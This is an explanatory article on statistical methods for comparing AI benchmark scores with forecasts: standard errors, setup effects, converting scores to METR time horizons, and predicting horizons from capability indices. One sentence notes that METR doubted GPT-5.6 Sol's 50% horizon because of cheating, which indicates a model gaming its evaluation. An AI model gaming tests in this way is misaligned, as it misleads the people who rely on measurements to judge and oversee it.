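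Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem. A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials and gives more weight to the more precise ones, but some trials report an average without a standard deviation. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, says the simplest remedy is to borrow the standard deviation from one or more other trials. It cites two case studies in which borrowing gave roughly correct results, but advises against it when most of the trials lack a standard deviation. It also recommends repeating the analysis with different borrowed values.

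For pass-or-fail benchmarks, the score and the number of items determine most of the variance, so the analyst rarely needs to borrow all of it. The quantities worth borrowing are the split between items and runs, the correlation within groups and the correlation between two models' results, because these can't be calculated from the total score. With partial credit, the analyst may also need to borrow the standard deviation of the item scores.

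Borrowing assumes that the missing value resembles the observed ones. Weir, Butcher and colleagues (2018) reviewed the available methods in *Dealing with missing standard deviation and mean values in meta-analysis* and found that several rely on this assumption. For benchmarks, the assumption can fail badly. With groups of ten items, GSM-Symbolic's $\rho$ of 0.74 makes the standard error 2.8 times as large, while the typical SWE-bench Verified value of 0.034 makes it only 1.14 times as large. The values differ because variants of one template resemble each other far more than tasks from one repository do.

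Another easy mistake is to borrow a standard error when the formula needs a standard deviation. The standard error depends on the number of items, so a standard error of 2.2 points on a 500-item benchmark becomes 4.9 points on a 100-item one, even if the items are equally variable. Cochrane warns that medical papers occasionally confuse the two statistics.

Borrowing a large standard error makes an analyst slower to conclude that one model beats another but quicker to conclude that a forecast fits the evidence, so it is not always the cautious choice. Suppose the forecast was 90% and the model scored 85%. With a standard error of 2.5 points, the score is two standard errors below the forecast, which counts against the forecast. If the analyst doubles the standard error to be safe, the score is only one standard error below, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

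One method in Weir and colleagues' review is to run the analysis twice, once with the smallest observed variance and once with the largest. If the conclusion is the same both times, the choice of borrowed value doesn't matter. But *Reported methods for handling missing change standard deviations in meta-analyses*, a review of work on exercise therapy for heart failure, found no meta-analysis that reported testing how its imputed standard deviations affected the result.

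### Comparing two models from their totals

Suppose an old model answers 170 of 200 items correctly and a new one answers 176. The scores are 85% and 88%, and each has a standard error of about 2.5 points or slightly less. The standard error of the 3-point gap depends on how many items only one of the models solved. If the new model alone solved a share $q_B$ of the items and the old model alone solved a share $q_A$, Wang's formula for it is

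$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\frac{q_A + q_B - (q_B - q_A)^2}{n}}$$

The totals determine the difference between the two shares, 6 items out of 200, but not their sum. The sum is smallest, at 6 items, if the new model solved everything the old one did and 6 items more. The standard error is then about 1.2 points. The sum is largest if the old model's 30 failures and the new model's 24 are all different items. It is then 54 items, and the standard error is about 3.7 points.

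An analyst can also work from the correlation $r$ between the two models' results, using a formula that Miller gives:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) puts this correlation between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks. The table shows what each assumption implies. The last column is the gap divided by its standard error, and a value above 1.96 is usually considered significant.

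| Assumption | Items only one model solved | Standard error of the gap (points) | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model solved everything the old one did | 6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Correlation of 0.7 | about 14 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | about 24 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | about 33 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Independent results | about 47 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| No item defeated both models | 54 | 3.7 | 0.8 |

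The same published totals are therefore consistent with either a significant or a non-significant result, but a significant one is less likely. It would require a correlation above 0.8, which is outside Anthropic's range and above the average of 0.73 that Kwa and colleagues found on METR's tasks.

The normal approximation is also unreliable here, because the result depends only on the few items where the models differ. If the new model alone solved 7 items and the old one alone solved 1, $z$ is 2.1, which looks significant. An exact sign test gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1, in either direction, which is 7%. For 6 to 0 it is 3%. By this test, the six-item gap is significant only if the old model solved no item that the new one failed.

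When no correlation is available, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the gap is about the same as that of a single score, which is equivalent to assuming a correlation of 0.5. Wang derives it from a model in which two equally able systems have the same chance $u$ of passing an item, and $u$ follows a $\text{Beta}(p, 1-p)$ distribution across items. The variance of the difference on one item is $2u(1-u)$, which averages to $p(1-p)$ across items, the same as the variance of a single score.

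The rule fits the measured values fairly well. The typical standard errors are 2.2 points for one score and 1.9 for a gap on SWE-bench Verified, and 1.6 and 1.5 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Wang notes exceptions, such as multiple-choice tests on which models do little better than guessing. The errors there are closer to the independent case. The rule also applies to one run per item. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing reduced the standard error of a gap from 6 points to 4, and also averaging many runs reduced it to between 1 and 2. A gap between two averaged scores may therefore be much clearer than the totals suggest.

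Comparing many models also raises the risk of finding a false difference. Six models form 15 pairs, so if all six were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 0.75 false differences on average. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their ranking were supported only after accounting for both the pairing of results by question and the number of comparisons. An analyst who has only the totals can correct for the number of comparisons but not for the pairing.

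### Differences in how the test was run

These error bars cover only chance variation, not differences in the prompt, the software around the model or the rules for extracting its answer. In 2024, Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and measured 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

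Chance is unlikely to explain that gap. Both organisations used the same questions, so the choice of questions affected both scores alike, and only variation between runs could make them differ by chance. Even if Anthropic ran the test only once, the binomial formula gives the gap a standard error of at most about 3.5 points, and the gap is nearly three times that size.

GPQA Diamond has since become less sensitive to settings. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that average scores for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures. Chance alone could produce a range that wide on 198 questions.

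The problem now arises in tests of agents. According to Epoch AI, changing the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, alters results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The way the evaluator connects to the model can affect results even more. The developer Minimax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and a standard one. Some providers of open-weight models also cut answers short or return errors, which an evaluator may count as failures.

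Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, explain why a standard error misses such effects. They treat a model's result on an item as the sum of its true ability on that item, shifts caused by the wording, settings and context, and random error. Testing more items or repeating the runs averages out the random error, but not a shift caused by the settings, which is the same on every run. The omission may be large, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the correct ones 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

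The best protection is to compare scores that one evaluator produced with one setup, because shifts that affect all the models equally cancel. If the scores come from different setups, the analyst can combine the chance error with an assumed spread for differences between setups. For example, if setups typically move a SWE-bench Verified score by 5 points, the combined standard error is $\sqrt{2.2^2 + 5^2}$, or about 5.5 points. Doubling the number of tasks would lower it only to 5.2.

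## Estimating a time horizon from an overall score

An analyst can't directly compare a forecast of time horizons with a benchmark score such as 60%. METR worked out a conversion in July 2025 for its comparison of domains, because it had only overall percentages for some benchmarks. The conversion relies on estimated task lengths and an assumed slope.

Few benchmarks include data on how long their tasks take people, so METR often had to estimate these times. For LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, it assumed typical times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems. The AIME allows 180 minutes for 15 questions, and METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. Under that assumption, the longest takes about 24 minutes and the shortest about 5.

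On some benchmarks, METR then increased the length it assigned to tasks that people often fail. The adjusted length is the total time people would spend if they attempted the task one after another until somebody succeeded. METR estimated that one person in ten solves the last AIME question, so its length rises from 24 minutes to about four hours. The trend in horizons is fairly sensitive to such choices, so an analyst should record the assumed task lengths along with the assumed slope.

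### Fitting the curve

Suppose a toy benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes, and a model passes 90%, 75%, 50% and 25% of them. The odds of success are 9 to 1, 3 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 3, so they fall by a factor of three each time the length quadruples. The 50% horizon is 64 minutes. The slope β, the fall in log-odds per doubling of length, is half the natural logarithm of 3, or 0.55.

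Real results never fit the curve exactly. When METR had results for individual items, or for difficulty groups such as easy, medium and hard, it fitted both the horizon and the slope by maximum likelihood, much as it did for its own suite.

If we knew only the toy benchmark's overall score of 60%, many combinations of horizon and slope (β) would fit it equally well. For example, a horizon of 74 minutes with a β of 0.4 and a horizon of 57 minutes with a β of 1.0 both predict 60%. METR therefore set β to 0.6, roughly the average across models on its original task suite, and looked for the horizon that reproduces the score.

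A longer horizon always predicts a higher score, so METR could use a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible answers. In the toy benchmark, a horizon of 32 minutes predicts a score of 50%, which is too low, and 128 minutes predicts 70%, which is too high. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 64 minutes, predicts 60.4%. A few more steps lead to 62 minutes, close to the 64 minutes estimated from the group results.

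On multiple-choice tests, models get some answers right by guessing. METR allows for this with an extra term $c$, the chance of guessing correctly:

$$P(\text{success}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

It sets $c$ to zero for open questions, to $1/n$ for questions with $n$ options, and to 1/1000 for the AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If the toy benchmark consisted of four-option questions, this correction would reduce the horizon for a score of 60% from 62 minutes to 26. The 50% horizon would then be the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success before guessing is counted, so its predicted success rate at that length would be 62.5%.

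METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if length affects success too weakly, meaning that more than half of the models have a β below 0.25. At that slope, the odds of failure rise by a factor of only 1.28 each time the length doubles, compared with 1.82 at a β of 0.6. METR left out Video-MME, a test of questions about videos, because video length was too weakly related to difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. By extrapolation, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

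An analyst who has only an overall score can't apply this rule, because it requires a measured β. The binary search would return a horizon for Video-MME too, and the analyst couldn't tell from the result that it was meaningless.

Some records contain a failure rate instead of a score. For Tesla's self-driving software, METR took the average distance between driver takeovers and converted it to driving time. If failures are equally likely at every moment and come every $k$ minutes on average, the 50% horizon is $k \ln 2$, or about 0.69$k$. This calculation assumes a constant failure rate instead of a slope.

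### When the assumed slope matters

The table gives the horizon for different scores on the toy benchmark, without guessing.

| Overall score | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 seconds | 73 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| 50% | 32 minutes | 32 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 60% | 74 minutes | 62 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 80% | 8.8 hours | 4.7 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 40 hours | 14 hours | 7 hours |

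At 50%, the slope makes no difference, because the task lengths are symmetrical around 32 minutes. At 90%, the estimated horizon is longer than the longest task, which takes about four hours, so the estimate relies on extending the assumed curve past the data. METR warns of large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length, and recommends the method only when a benchmark has too few subsets of results to estimate β.

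Chance error in the score also affects the horizon. If the toy benchmark has 100 tasks, a score of 60% has a standard error of 4.9 points. With β fixed at 0.6, moving the score one standard error in each direction gives horizons of 45 to 87 minutes, a wider range than the 57 to 74 minutes from changing the slope. At 90%, the standard error is 3 points and the range is 9.5 to 23 hours, much narrower than the 7 to 40 hours from changing the slope. An analyst who reports only the chance error therefore understates the uncertainty most for the strongest models.

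The curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score has no matching horizon, but the analyst can still calculate a lower bound. For 40 passes out of 40, the lower limit of the Wilson interval is about 91%. On the toy benchmark, this corresponds to a horizon of at least 17 hours if β is 0.6, or at least 8 hours if β is 1.0.

A wrong slope also distorts estimates of growth, because it shifts the horizons estimated from low and high scores in opposite directions. Suppose models improve from 10% to 90% and the true β is 1.0. Their horizon has doubled 7.4 times, but an analyst who assumes a β of 0.6 will find 9.4 doublings and overestimate the rate of progress. If the true β is 0.4, the horizon has doubled 12.5 times, and the same analyst will underestimate the rate.

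METR's series contained a small error of this kind. In a 2026 analysis, METR explained that its curve-fitting had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. As in the toy benchmark, this tended to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones. Correcting the error in March 2026 reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### Checks against more detailed results

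METR tested the conversion on benchmarks for which it had more than an overall score. On its own task suite, the horizons from overall scores were usually within 25% of those from the full method, and always within a factor of two. Most of the difference probably arose because the full method gives less weight to large task families. This test favoured the conversion, because the assumed slope of 0.6 was the average for that suite.

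On LiveCodeBench, the conversion made horizons grow too fast because the true β is much higher than 0.6. For example, the search converted o4-mini's high overall score into a very long horizon, but the results by difficulty group put its horizon only somewhat above those of other models.

The high slope on LiveCodeBench depends partly on METR's assumption that a typical hard problem takes five times as long as a typical easy one. METR calculated that hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long for the slope to match the one on its own suite, which seems unlikely. A 40-fold difference in length is 5.3 doublings and a fivefold difference is 2.3, so the same drop in success over fewer doublings implies a β of roughly 1.4 on LiveCodeBench.

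For GPQA Diamond, METR also reports that the conversion made growth too steep, and attributes this to β being lower for the strongest models. But in the toy benchmark, assuming too high a slope for strong models has the opposite effect, making their horizons too short and growth too slow. METR may have made a wording mistake, since it calls LiveCodeBench "the opposite" case but describes both trends as too steep. The data may also have contributed, because METR took the overall scores from results it had collected online for similar benchmarks and the per-question results from Epoch AI.

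On the AIME, the trend from overall scores was also steeper than the one from per-question results. This was probably because the overall scores lacked models from early 2024, which is METR's explanation. A better value of β would not have corrected for the missing models.

Using one slope for every model is reasonable as long as the models took the same test. When METR predicted models' results on task families left out of the fit, a single shared slope was more accurate than a separate slope for each model, apparently because estimating so many slopes added more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy. The LiveCodeBench result shows that using a slope from one benchmark on another is much riskier.

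The assumed shape of the curve can also cause errors at particular task lengths. Over one stretch of lengths, METR's tasks are about equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this when they re-estimated the horizons of six models in the range of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. A horizon converted from an overall score has the same weakness in this range, even if the slope is right.

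In METR's comparison of domains, the large differences in time horizon are more reliable than the growth rates. As of mid-2025, horizons in science questions, mathematics contests and programming were between about 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. On OSWorld, which tests operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR couldn't estimate β for OSWorld, but changing β from 0.4 to 1.0 in the toy benchmark changes the horizon by at most a factor of about six, so a wrong slope alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

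### How much the trend depends on individual results

The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* applied the same idea to METR's own suite. It calculated each model's horizon from its overall accuracy, the distribution of task lengths and a constant slope of 0.7, ignoring which tasks the model had passed. The resulting horizons still followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

A METR employee, commenting on the post in a personal capacity, explained why. The tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of length, and the models' overall scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. METR's original tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, or about 17 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon should add about 6 points to the score. Another commenter gave overall scores of 66% for o3 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. At 6 points per doubling, that 9-point difference implies that the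 horizon grew by a factor of 2.8. METR's TH1.0 horizons for the two models were 94 and 289 minutes, a factor of 3.1.

The contributor suspected that the logistic curve makes the trend almost inevitable, since every extra task solved lengthens the horizon. The METR employee replied that other curves also give an exponential trend. Another reply was that the trend depends on when models solve the extra tasks, so if scores had stayed flat for a year, the same formula would have shown no growth.

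The reconstruction suggests that detailed results add little to the trend, at least while scores are in the middle of the range. But its success could also mean that a single number leaves out important differences between models. Suppose one model passes 90%, 75%, 50% and 25% of the tasks in the toy benchmark's four groups, while another passes 60% in every group. Both score 60% overall, so the search gives both a horizon of 62 minutes, even though the second model has no 50% horizon because its success rate doesn't depend on task length.

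Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a real example of uneven results. It succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours and on none of those that take two to four hours. METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes. The longer group contained only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. A reader would need the detailed results, not just the overall score, to see that the estimate depends heavily on a few tasks in one subject.

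Sometimes the two methods' estimates would move in opposite directions. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This change could only raise the overall score, so a search with a fixed slope would have returned a longer horizon. But with the full method, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had been making the fitted curve shallow, and without them the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

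The full method's answer is not necessarily better in such a case, since it is odd for a model's horizon to fall when its results improve. But the experiment shows that a very strong model's horizon depends on the slope even when every result is available. An analyst does not need per-item results to estimate a doubling time from many models with middling scores. Overall scores are much less reliable for the newest and strongest model, whose horizon often determines whether a forecast came true.

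### Filling in a missing 80% horizon

A forecast may be about the 80% horizon when only the 50% horizon is available. At an 80% success rate, the odds are 4 to 1. Setting the log-odds in the curve equal to $\ln 4$ and solving for the task length gives

$$h_{80} = h_{50} \times 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$$

where $\ln 4$ is about 1.39. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 1.1 hours if β is 0.4, 2.4 hours if it is 0.6 and 3.6 hours if it is 0.8. The slope therefore matters a great deal here, even for a model whose 50% horizon is well measured.

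Before using a published β, the analyst has to check which logarithm it belongs to. METR gives the conversion as

$$h_{80} = h_{50} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This formula is correct if β is the fall in log-odds per unit of the natural logarithm of length. That β is 1.44 times the β per doubling, so 0.6 per doubling becomes 0.87. Using 0.6 here by mistake gives the 12-hour model an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours instead of 2.4. Nguyen and Fithian give β per doubling, as METR did in its comparison of domains, but Kwa and colleagues write the logarithm without a base.

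If a source doesn't name the base, the analyst can calculate β from a model's published 80% and 50% horizons. β per doubling is $\ln 4$ divided by the number of doublings between the two horizons. The table shows β calculated this way for six models that METR measured on TH1.1, along with their published 80% horizons and those that a β of 0.6 would give.

| Model | Published 50% horizon | Published 80% horizon | 80% horizon if β = 0.6 | β from the published pair |
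|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 24 min | 24 min | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 43 min | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 1 h 5 min | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 2 h 25 min | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 1 h 9 min | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 1 h 11 min | 0.71 |

The values for the first three models date from before METR's correction of March 2026, so their true slopes are probably somewhat steeper. The values for the last three date from after the correction and still range from 0.41 to 0.71. For Claude Opus 4.6, a β of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon twice as long as the published one. Confusing the two logarithms would give 1 hour 11 minutes, almost exactly the right answer, so checking against that model alone would not reveal the mistake. For o3, the same mistake gives 12 minutes instead of 24.

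Using the same slope for every model also ranks the models in the same order at 50% and 80% success. Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a shorter 80% horizon. If METR had published only the 50% values, an analyst using one slope would have ranked these two models in the wrong order at 80%, whatever slope they chose.

These figures support a central value of about 0.6 for β on METR's suite. When METR fitted one slope to all models and corrected for noise in the task lengths, it got horizons of 7 hours 51 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which imply a β of 0.58. For individual models, the published pairs in the table imply values between about 0.4 and 0.7.

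GPT-5.6 Sol has a listed 50% horizon of 11 hours 18 minutes, but its 80% horizon is missing. If β is between 0.4 and 0.7, the 80% horizon is between about 1 and 3 hours. This range does not account for the doubts METR (2026) raised about the 50% value because of cheating.

The analyst also has to know which kind of 80% horizon the forecast refers to. The LessWrong post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* defines the "typical" horizon as the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty for its length, and the "marginal" horizon as the length at which it has an 80% chance of succeeding at a randomly chosen task. The marginal horizon is shorter at 80% because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it, but the two horizons are equal at 50%.

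Typical and marginal horizons can differ greatly. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the post's statistical model gave a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's original estimate was 15 minutes, which the post first described as a typical horizon. METR staff replied that their figure is closer to a marginal horizon, because the curve is fitted to all tasks of each length, both easy and hard. The post's author agreed that the first description was wrong but doubted that METR's figure matches either definition.

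A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got marginal 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. The statistician suspected that the post's model treated errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty, which would make its marginal horizons too short. An analyst comparing a filled-in value with METR's published series should therefore use the slope from METR's curves, because the slope from a model that estimates each task's difficulty separately gives a different kind of 80% horizon.

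## Estimating an untested model from its other scores

Most models that METR has never tested have scores on other benchmarks. If models that did well on those benchmarks have also had long time horizons, an analyst can predict the missing horizon from the scores. The analyst usually combines each model's scores into one number, then fits a line relating that number to the horizons METR has measured.

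### The Epoch Capabilities Index

For the first step, analysts often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes, or a variant of it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It is similar to item response theory, but whole benchmarks take the place of items:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%.

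The method needs only ordinary percentage scores, not per-item results, and it works when many scores are missing. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs, after dropping models with three scores or fewer. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to those scores by least squares. They fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI uses a different scale, on which the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130.

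New benchmarks are hard to place on the scale. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the data can't show whether the benchmark is hard or extremely hard, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty in such cases. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images.

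### From the index to a time horizon

For the second step, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. They used about 60% of the models that had both, and kept the rest to test the result:

$$h = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

The horizon $h$ is in minutes. o3 has a capability of 2.51, which gives a predicted horizon of 108 minutes. METR's original estimate was 110. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which gives a predicted horizon of about 3 hours, compared with METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. The line is steep, so an error of 0.1 in a model's capability changes its predicted horizon by about 45%.

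The predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.85 on the models kept for testing, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks mostly did worse. GPQA Diamond had an $R^2$ of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than giving every model the average horizon. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but Ho and colleagues point out that it shared only about ten models with METR's data, and a high $R^2$ is easy to get with so few points.

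A high $R^2$ can also come from time alone. Capabilities and horizons have both risen steadily for years, so they would correlate strongly even if the index didn't predict which of two models from the same month had the longer horizon. For example, ECI and horizon rank three models from early 2026 differently. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, a page that compares that model with its rivals, gives GPT-5.4 an ECI of 160 and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro an ECI of 156. METR's horizon for GPT-5.4 is 5 hours 42 minutes, about the same as Gemini's and about half of Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

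Chance error in the horizons could explain some of this. But Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude models have done better on software benchmarks than expected from their general ECI. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so a line fitted to models from all developers will tend to predict horizons that are too short for Claude.

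### Predicting Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, one analyst tried to predict METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex before METR had them. Developers had reported few other scores for these two models, so the analyst added four newer benchmarks to Epoch AI's data and refitted the index on ten benchmarks of reasoning and agent work. The analyst then fitted a line from index scores to METR's time horizons using eight models from 2025, giving the strongest up to twice as much weight as the weakest.

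Opus 4.6 had four usable scores and GPT-5.3-Codex had three, but only one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, covered both. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. The method still gave Opus 4.6 a much longer horizon, mainly because Opus had scored very well on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that the index rated as the hardest benchmark. OpenAI had not reported an ARC-AGI-2 score for GPT-5.3-Codex.

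The analyst suspected that both developers had selectively published favorable scores, and noted that Anthropic had left out SWE-bench Pro. The analyst therefore made more cautious guesses than the fitted values, about 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. The analyst's Twitter followers, when polled, guessed an average of 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex.

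Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. When the analyst added them to the data, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-bench Pro rose. Few models had scores on these benchmarks, so adding one changed the difficulty estimates, which in turn changed the estimates for every model that depended on them. GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither had any new scores. The predicted horizon for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 11 hours.

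*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists the figures METR later published. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66), and GPT-5.3-Codex has a horizon of 5.8 hours (interval 3.2 to 14.3). METR's estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 5 hours 50 minutes, about half of the prediction. The analyst's guesses for the other two models fall within METR's intervals, but the intervals are so wide that this is a weak test. The ranking is more informative. The first fit ranked Opus 4.6 above GPT-5.3-Codex, as METR's estimates do, but adding Gemini's data reversed the order.

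It was reasonable to suspect that the developer had selected favorable scores, but correcting for this made the guess for Opus 4.6 too low. An analyst usually can't tell how much a developer's choice of benchmarks has raised a model's estimate. A safer check is to leave out each of the model's scores in turn and see how much the prediction changes. For Opus 4.6, leaving out ARC-AGI-2 would have shown that the result depended mainly on that test.

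### Anthropic's index and the jump to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. The model's *System Card* (2026) introduced Anthropic's version of the ECI, called the Anthropic ECI or AECI. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones that Anthropic doesn't publish. Few models and benchmarks link the internal data to the public data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI values with public ECI values. The two values for Claude Opus 4.7 differ by about 3 points.

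Anthropic used the index to look for a speed-up in its own progress. It kept only the models that had raised the company's highest score and used each of the three before Mythos Preview in turn as a breakpoint, fitting one straight line before it and another after it. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on the breakpoint. At the latest breakpoint, Claude Opus 4.6, the second line covers only two months and depends on a single new model.

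Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, and the company concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with staff, who attributed the gains to human research, but Anthropic withheld the details because it considered them too sensitive to publish.

The AECI value for Mythos Preview is also uncertain, because few benchmarks are hard enough to test the model well. Anthropic checked how much the choice of benchmarks mattered by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and based its error bars on the spread of the results. These error bars are probably too narrow. Any two refits share most of their benchmarks, so their results differ less than they would if each refit used a newly drawn set. For a simple average, this method gives an interval half as wide as it should be.

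### Reading values off a plot

The system card showed the AECI values only in a plot. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about the jump, put Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161. Donahue read the value for Mythos Preview as about 190. Anthropic later stated a value of 158.3 for it, calculated from a smaller set of evaluations. The change in evaluations could explain a difference of 3 points but not one of 30. The plot contains error bars, several trend lines and bars for individual benchmarks, so it is easy to read the wrong mark.

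An analyst can guard against such mistakes by first reading a point whose value is known. On this index, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet should be at 130. In its first plot, Anthropic instead gave that value to the October 2024 version, which has the same name. It corrected the mistake in the next system card.

This mistake doesn't harm a prediction if every value comes from the same plot, because it only shifts or stretches the whole scale. Misreading one model's score does matter, especially if that is the model whose horizon the analyst wants to predict. Each extra point on the AECI lengthens the predicted horizon by about 21%, and 3.7 extra points double it.

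*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) built an index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and also had to read some of the scores off charts by UK AISI and others. In one of UK AISI's simulated network attacks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it at all. Epoch AI couldn't use this result because the index needed the average number of steps completed, which UK AISI had not reported.

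### Predictions from 16 to 87 hours

For *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI read all the ECI values off Anthropic's plot. A line fitted to these values and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizons had an $R^2$ above 0.99. It predicted that Mythos Preview would have horizons of 40.3 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80%.

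*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reached 87 hours from the same plot by counting months of progress. The post took the steepest slope ratio, 4.28, and multiplied it by the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which gave about 8.6 months of progress at the old pace. Horizons had been doubling about every three months, so this was worth 2.86 doublings. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the result is

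$$12 \times 2^{2.86} \approx 87 \text{ hours}$$

The post's own reading of the plot implies a much smaller figure. A rise from 153 to 161 is about six months of progress at the old pace of 15.7 points a year. That is two doublings, which would give a horizon of 49 hours. The author noticed the mismatch and wondered whether the reading was wrong.

It was probably about right. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's next system card, which put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend that was rising by 13.6 points a year. The trend would have risen by about 2.3 points in the two months after Opus 4.6 came out, so Mythos Preview was about 8 points above the trend's level at the start of those two months. Most of the gap between 40 and 87 hours therefore comes from using the slope ratio instead of the size of the jump.

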